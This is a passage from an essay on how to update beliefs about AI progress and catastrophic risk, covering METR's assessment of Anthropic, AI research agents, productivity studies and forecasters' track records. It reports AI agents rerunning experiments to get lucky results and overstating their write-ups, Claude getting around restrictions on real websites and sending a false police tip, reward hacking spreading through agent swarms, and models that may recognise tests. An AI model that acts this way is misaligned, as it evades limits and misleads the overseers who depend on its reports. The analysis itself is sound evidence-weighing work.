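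Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, infers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the researchers themselves must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labour. After adjusting for the easiest discoveries having already been made, Cotra estimates that labour has increased about tenfold.

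The figure of ten depends on Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods requires about six times the labour, but it would require only about four times if labour mattered twice as much as experiments.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Progress doubled although the growth of computing power had not sped up, so a shortage of chips evidently does not stop extra labour from helping, though it could later.

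Mowshowitz changed his mind only a little because he had expected the result, while Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Both reactions can be reasonable, because the same evidence moves people by different amounts depending on how confident they already were. A finding that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false raises one person's confidence in the claim from 30% to 56%, but another's only from 90% to 96%.

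The assessment does not estimate danger either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Proofs, and counting the same evidence twice

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a certain logic problem takes a computer exponential time. A proof-checking program verified the argument, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum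 Speedups* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month.

Anyone who thought that AI could not produce first-rate original mathematics has to give up that view. The proofs are weaker evidence about other kinds of research, because a mathematician knows what counts as success before starting and a program can check the result. Companies also have little reason to announce the problems their systems failed to solve, so outsiders can't work out a success rate.

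The research group Epoch AI found that the measures on which AI has accelerated are mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers. Better training on such tasks could explain the time horizons, the assessment at Anthropic and the proofs, so it would be a mistake to treat them as three independent findings. Someone who had already updated on the time horizons should have found the proofs less surprising.

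Treating related findings as independent can cause a large error. Five independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise the estimate of the sceptic in the table from 0.12% to 23%. If the first has a ratio of 3 but the other four have ratios of only 1.2, because they share much the same cause, the estimate rises to about 0.7%. Commentary makes this mistake easier to make. A person who updates on METR's assessment, again on Cotra's essay about it, and again when a forecaster cites both has counted one study three times.

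### Where AI research agents fail

AI does much worse at choosing a question and recognising a dead end, which are harder to check automatically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method. The standard for comparison was a recent method invented by humans, which the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

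On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better-looking results by chance, and their write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models, which had probably been trained on the human paper, still could not fully match it. So the models have trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

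In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. To write its own paper, each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Kapoor and his colleagues later cited the study's rejected papers.

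The logs show that the agents tested promising ideas on small datasets that they had made or picked by hand, then presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

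Three research questions are a small sample. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Epoch AI's standard was also demanding, because its researchers chose a human method that had succeeded. Most human teams given the same chips would probably not have matched it. Still, METR's November tests gave a similar result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

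These failures are weaker evidence against early automation than they seem. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research by 2028 would also have expected most agents to fail such tests in 2026. Suppose that person gave failure an 80% chance, while someone who expects automation much later gave it 95%. The failures then favour the later date by a factor of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. A success would have favoured the earlier date by a factor of 0.20 / 0.05, or 4. The failures are also compatible with a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, as long as people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

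### Whether AI makes people more productive

In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks programmers could use AI on, with tools from the first half of that year. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Because of the random assignment, this is good evidence about those developers and tools, but it is very weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

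In February, METR (2026) reported figures for its failed follow-up study, which involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse to work without AI. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. A painkiller trial would have the same problem if everyone in severe pain refused to risk getting the placebo.

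AI reduced the time per task by 18% among the developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% among the new ones. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

Surveys don't reliably measure how much AI raises productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported gain in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff, who knew that people had misjudged such gains before, gave the lowest estimates of value. Counting output is little better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report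 for relying on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk, though METR agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low.

A newer study design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models on a single task, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

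### How far AI has spread

More than a billion people use AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Revenue is a poor measure of what AI adds, because a customer may gain far more than the price of a subscription or nothing at all.

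*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average. Someone would still have to check the work to find the third that was wrong, so an employer could not use this result to justify replacing two-thirds of the staff.

In computer security, AI can find flaws faster than institutions fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an outside review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The reviewers counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion, in which invention can be fast but institutions are slow to respond. The delay is not reassuring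 here, because attackers can exploit a flaw before maintainers fix it.

Slow adoption of AI is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden change across the economy. But it is almost no evidence for or against misalignment, since hospitals and law firms would probably adopt AI slowly whether or not a future superintelligence had the wrong aims.

### How AI systems behave

Evidence about misalignment has to come from what models do. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access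 for all its internal evaluations.

A company found these cases by looking for them, so they can't tell us how often such things happen. But they show that models sometimes ignore limits outside artificial tests, which is strong evidence against Quintin Pope's claim that alignment is basically solved. They are much weaker evidence that a more capable model would try to take control, because a model can get around a restriction to finish its task without having any further aim.

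*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Preregistration makes it harder to select only the striking results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, and rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

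Geoffrey Irving hopes that AI systems could keep one another in check, but if one agent's misconduct spreads to the agents around it, ten AI supervisors may provide little more protection than one. However, the agents in the experiments were copying a shortcut they had seen. The experiments don't show that agents would conspire against people, or that agents assigned to look for cheating would join in.

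The security startup Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In June, METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The two tests are too different to show that OpenAI solved the problem in six months, but Gray Swan's results show that a very capable model need not cheat often. This is mildly encouraging, unless the better models are also better at recognising when they are being tested.

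Because models may recognise tests, people are tempted to read every result as support for what they already believe. Someone who fears AI may take cheating as a sign of misalignment and good behaviour as a sign of concealment. A sceptic may dismiss high benchmark scores because benchmarks are not real work, then cite low scores as proof that AI is overrated. Both ways of reasoning violate Bayes' rule, because if one result of a test raises a probability, the opposite result has to lower it.

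Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. They expect a test to catch it cheating 90% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't, because ordinary training flaws also lead to cheating. Catching the model cheating multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the 20% to 27%. A clean result multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, which lowers the 20% to about 6%. Before the test, the person should expect cheating with a probability of 66%. The average of the two possible updated estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.66 × 27% + 0.34 × 6%, which is 20% again, so nobody can expect a test to move them, on average, in the direction they prefer.

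If a dangerous model often recognised the test and so produced a clean result 30% of the time instead of 10%, the ratio for a clean result would become 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, which is much weaker evidence of safety. The ratio for cheating would also fall, to 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.2. Anyone who discounts a model's good behaviour because it may be hiding something therefore has to give less weight to its bad behaviour as well.

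## Judging forecasters by their records

Few people can examine METR's data or a model's logs themselves, so most have to decide whose judgement to trust. One way is to look at who has been right before. This works well for weather forecasters, who make the same kind of forecast every day and learn the next morning whether they were right. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction this way, so people score forecasts of AI progress instead and hope that skill at those carries over to forecasting extinction.

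### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt to test this, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts) or experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. They answered 172 questions about the next few years, the next few decades and the rest of the century.

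Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers of the tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* mostly paid for other things, such as arguments that persuaded other participants and correct forecasts of smaller disasters that might lead to larger ones. They also paid participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This gives participants a reason to think hard about a question nobody can settle, but someone can predict the others' forecasts perfectly and still be wrong about the risk.

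The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause it by 2100, and the experts gave 3%. The two groups' forecasts did not converge after months of argument. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought the arguments had been superficial. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the small fraction of participants he met. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, but participants had 59 questions to discuss. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had come before earlier disappointments, and he could not get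 them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. If his experience was typical, the tournament is weaker evidence than its design suggests of what careful people would conclude after a thorough argument.

### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems then achieved. MATH tests mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension.

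| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in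 both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance, while a sample of the educated public did far worse. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that assumes nothing will change is accurate only until something does, so it is not much use for judging the risk of an unprecedented disaster. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending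 the trend.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the rest of the century, and the correlations were all close to zero. Neither the sceptics nor the worried participants can therefore dismiss the other side as poor forecasters in general. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that success on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill with rare events. A good record on AI in particular could still be useful evidence, because most of the 38 questions were about something else.

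### What the AI questions are worth

The last column of the table contains likelihood ratios. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get a combined ratio of about 65. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

The results are not independent, because all four depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly. Anyone who expected that in 2022 would have expected high scores on every test. In the extreme case, any AI good enough to win gold at the olympiad would also have reached the other three scores. Those three results would then add no information, and the combined ratio would be only 3.7. The right figure is somewhere between 3.7 and 65, and probably much nearer 3.7 because the results so obviously share a cause.

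Even a ratio of 65 would concern only the speed of progress, so it shouldn't be applied directly to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. Doing that would multiply odds of about 1 to 262 by 65, giving 65 to 262, or 20%. After the tournament, the institute asked the superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction rose only to 1%. A superforecaster who learns that AI is progressing faster than expected therefore has reason to move towards 1%, and perhaps somewhat higher if AGI comes so early that there is little time to work on alignment, but the four results don't justify a move to 20%.

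The next large batch of forecasting questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a ratio of 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1. A group that gives low probabilities to dramatic events gains a little credit each time nothing happens and loses a lot when something does. A few years without such events are therefore only weak evidence about which group is right.

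### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd compares forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and finds the same pattern as in the tournament. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that a forecaster would have done pretty well by taking what those executives expected within six months and predicting it would take six to 18 months.

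He is equally strict about his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected the best model to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, close to the 97% he had expected for 2030. He gave a 7% chance to AI solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, which happened in September 2026. Gary Marcus did worse on the same subject. When Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

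Todd attributes his errors mainly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, which led him to place many of his forecasts halfway between that rate and the older, slower one. He also misread low scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test has improved about as much as one that goes from 10% to 20%, so the rise to 4% was a sign that much larger gains were near.

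He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. That counts in favour of people who expect AI to spread slowly. His forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and nearly all of them were about benchmarks or revenue during a single period of acceleration. Whoever expects the most progress looks wisest in such a period, just as someone who always predicts a stock market crash looks wise during one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a useful check because its 421 forecasters already expected a great deal of progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to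 something extremely bad, such as extinction.

The forecasters' median predictions for 2025 were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks. They expected 88% on a coding test where the best model reached 81%, and 62% on a security test where the best reached 82%. They expected three AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. On the benchmarks, the forecasters with the shortest timelines were no more accurate than the rest. So even among people who follow AI closely, one year's results could not show whose long-range view was better.

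### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of "AI 2027", has one of the best-known records. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year story, "What 2026 Looks Like". Collier (2026) reviews it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo expected that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run for longer, in organised groups, before answering. He expected AI assistants to arrive properly in 2026, but not to have affected economic growth by then. All of this was close to what happened.

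He was wrong about several other things. He thought AI propaganda would help split the internet into partisan versions, and that new chip factories would open quickly enough to ease the shortage. He also expected companies to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader judged 19 of the 35 claims for 2022 to 2024 totally correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 totally incorrect. That is 54% correct, or 67% with half credit for the middle group. The share of totally correct claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The result is impressive for such specific claims, but it also shows how quickly even a good forecaster becomes less accurate about years further ahead.

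Other people have graded the same scenario more generously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo that "he got it all right", and only then listed misses. Alexander and Kokotajlo had written AI 2027 together. One of the misses shows how much the score depends on the grader. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. A grader could count this as a hit because the restrictions came, or as a miss because the date was wrong. Someone who decides after the event which parts of a claim mattered can turn a moderate score into a very good or very bad one.

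People also remember a successful scenario because it succeeded. Suppose 100 people had each written a scenario in 2021, and each had a 3% chance of doing this well by luck. There would be a 95% chance that at least one did, and people would be discussing that one in 2026. Luck probably doesn't fully explain Kokotajlo's success, since few people wrote anything so detailed and he could explain the reasoning behind each step. Asked how much his record should make people believe "AI 2027", he told Collier "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The newer scenario covers fewer years but many more changes in technology, so he thinks it should be harder to get right.

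### The revisions to "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write "AI 2027", have changed their forecasts several times and published the changes. The table shows the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, as reported in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means roughly AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

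| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Changing a forecast is not a fault, but always changing it in the same direction suggests the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland kept moving his predicted date earlier, by 29 years in all. He could probably have made much of that change sooner.

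Several newspapers misreported later revisions to the *AI 2027* forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the story in 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but their medians were later. A forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030, and spread the other 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%. The newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was.

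The authors have also graded their own scenario. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while the best score on a coding test was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. Its authors called the scenario's prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error. China also had not merged its AI projects as predicted.

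During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved up their forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

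Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They are known for expecting very fast progress, and they had again expected too little. This supports shorter timelines, but it is also a reason to be careful with their models, which may be wrong in other ways too. Their new forecasts have not been confirmed either, and the most important claims in "AI 2027", about superintelligence and what it would do to people, remain untested.

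### Pinker's predictions

Alexander uses Steven Pinker's record against him, citing statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the two took part in a debate about simple problems that the language models of the time could not solve, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

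The 2022 guess was wrong. The 2023 remark is harder to score because Pinker named no measure and no date. The measure matters because time horizons have grown exponentially since then, while a test score can't grow that way for long before reaching its limit of 100%. "I doubt" could also mean a probability of 10% or 45%. On any reasonable reading, Pinker expected much less than what followed. But Alexander selected these statements to embarrass an opponent, and a fair record would include everything Pinker had predicted about AI.

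Pinker began his November reply with Alexander's own forecasts. He pointed out that 2027, the most likely year in "AI 2027", was about six weeks away, and that Alexander's odds made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio becoming the Republican nominee in 2028. He acknowledged that the authors' medians were later. Asking for both forecasters' records is reasonable, but a forecast about 2027 could not have failed by November 2026. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, that will be only moderate evidence against the scenario, because its authors never gave that year most of the probability. A failed forecast by Alexander also would not make Pinker's guess about the trophies any better.

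### Early alarms and lists of failures

Pinker's side can point to a much longer history of forecasts with dates that were too early. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who originated the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That same year Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, expected machines to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists these and many more.

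These brilliant people had inside knowledge and were still wrong by decades, which is a good reason to distrust confidence based on expertise alone. But a list of only failures can't show how often such forecasts fail. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has one hit and four misses among its settled forecasts, but its compilers look for the loudest predictions, and the people who make those are probably less accurate than most.

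The State of AI Report avoids this problem by publishing about ten predictions every year and grading all of them the next. Of 69 predictions, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those partly right. Readers can learn little from even a complete record without some measure of how hard the predictions were. Anyone can score 100% by predicting that July will be warmer than January in London. The tournament is more informative because everyone answered the same questions, so readers can compare forecasters with one another and with a simple rule.

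### Carrying credit to other questions

Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete is one of the misses in the AI Forecast Ledger. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, written for the conservative site Townhall, that Hinton has since admitted the error. The miss is a good reason to discount Hinton's forecasts about jobs, but a much weaker reason to discount his estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

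The same restriction applies to forecasters who have done well. Suppose a reader gives 30% to AI doing most AI research by 2030, and 5% to catastrophe if it does, so the risk by that route is 1.5%. The reader then raises the 30% to 60% after learning that a forecaster who expects this change has an excellent record on the speed of progress. The risk doubles to 3%. If the forecaster also gives 50% to catastrophe after the change, and the reader adopts that figure because of the same record, the risk becomes 30%, and nine-tenths of it comes from trusting the forecaster on a question the record doesn't cover.

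Pinker's failed predictions are likewise a reason to give little weight to his doubts about how capable AI will become, but they barely affect his argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance.

Some forecasts bear more directly on the disputed question. In his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and that people would then argue about the confusing results. Collier agrees that this happened a lot in 2025. But this was a single forecast, and it was as much about researchers as about AI. A forecaster who had correctly predicted how often several generations of models would break rules, and how often their developers would notice, would deserve more trust about misalignment than one who had only predicted test scores.

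## Using expert opinion and allowing for motives

Some forecasters have a track record of predicting how fast AI improves, but almost nobody has one for predicting how dangerous it will be. A reader can still give some weight to what people who study AI believe. But expert estimates of the danger can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and many of these experts have something to gain from a particular answer.

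### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has surveyed a standing panel of experts about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year.

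Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

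| AI-caused global catastrophe | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI accounts for most of the danger. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

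The panel does expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such estimates depend heavily on the threshold. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The panel's figure for the same date was 1% or less, but MIT's experts could count $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic.

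Someone can consistently expect AI to do a great deal of good and still see a 10% chance that it kills hundreds of millions of people. In the spring, 57.5% of the experts on the panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

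### The panel's timelines and its record

The spring survey also covered AGI, defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

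The 2050 date for a 50% chance of AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is only 80% likely. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance on that assumption has to reach 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, which it does about halfway between 2050 and 2065. A typical expert's date for an overall 50% chance is therefore nearer 2057 than 2050.

The institute published no earlier AGI date from the panel to compare with this one. But nine months earlier it had asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. These changes are modest, and about three-quarters of the participants moved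 by less than one level in either direction.

The panel has also underestimated progress so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so luck could explain part of it, but it can't explain the results in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. By November 2026 AI had reached that FrontierMath score and had solved, or substantially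 helped to solve, the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

These errors are a good reason to think rapid progress is more likely than the panel did, but they are much weaker evidence on whether 10% is the right risk if progress is rapid. The panel also gave its AGI dates months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecast forward to 2027, so 2050 is not the experts' response to that evidence.

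Critics found a problem in the wording of another question. The first version of the panel's white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events, and a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. That expert should expect an average share of 26% (0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10%). Some panellists probably misread the question and gave their own probability, so nobody can work out the experts' probabilities from the answers. The institute corrected the report.

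### Adding one's own odds of rapid progress

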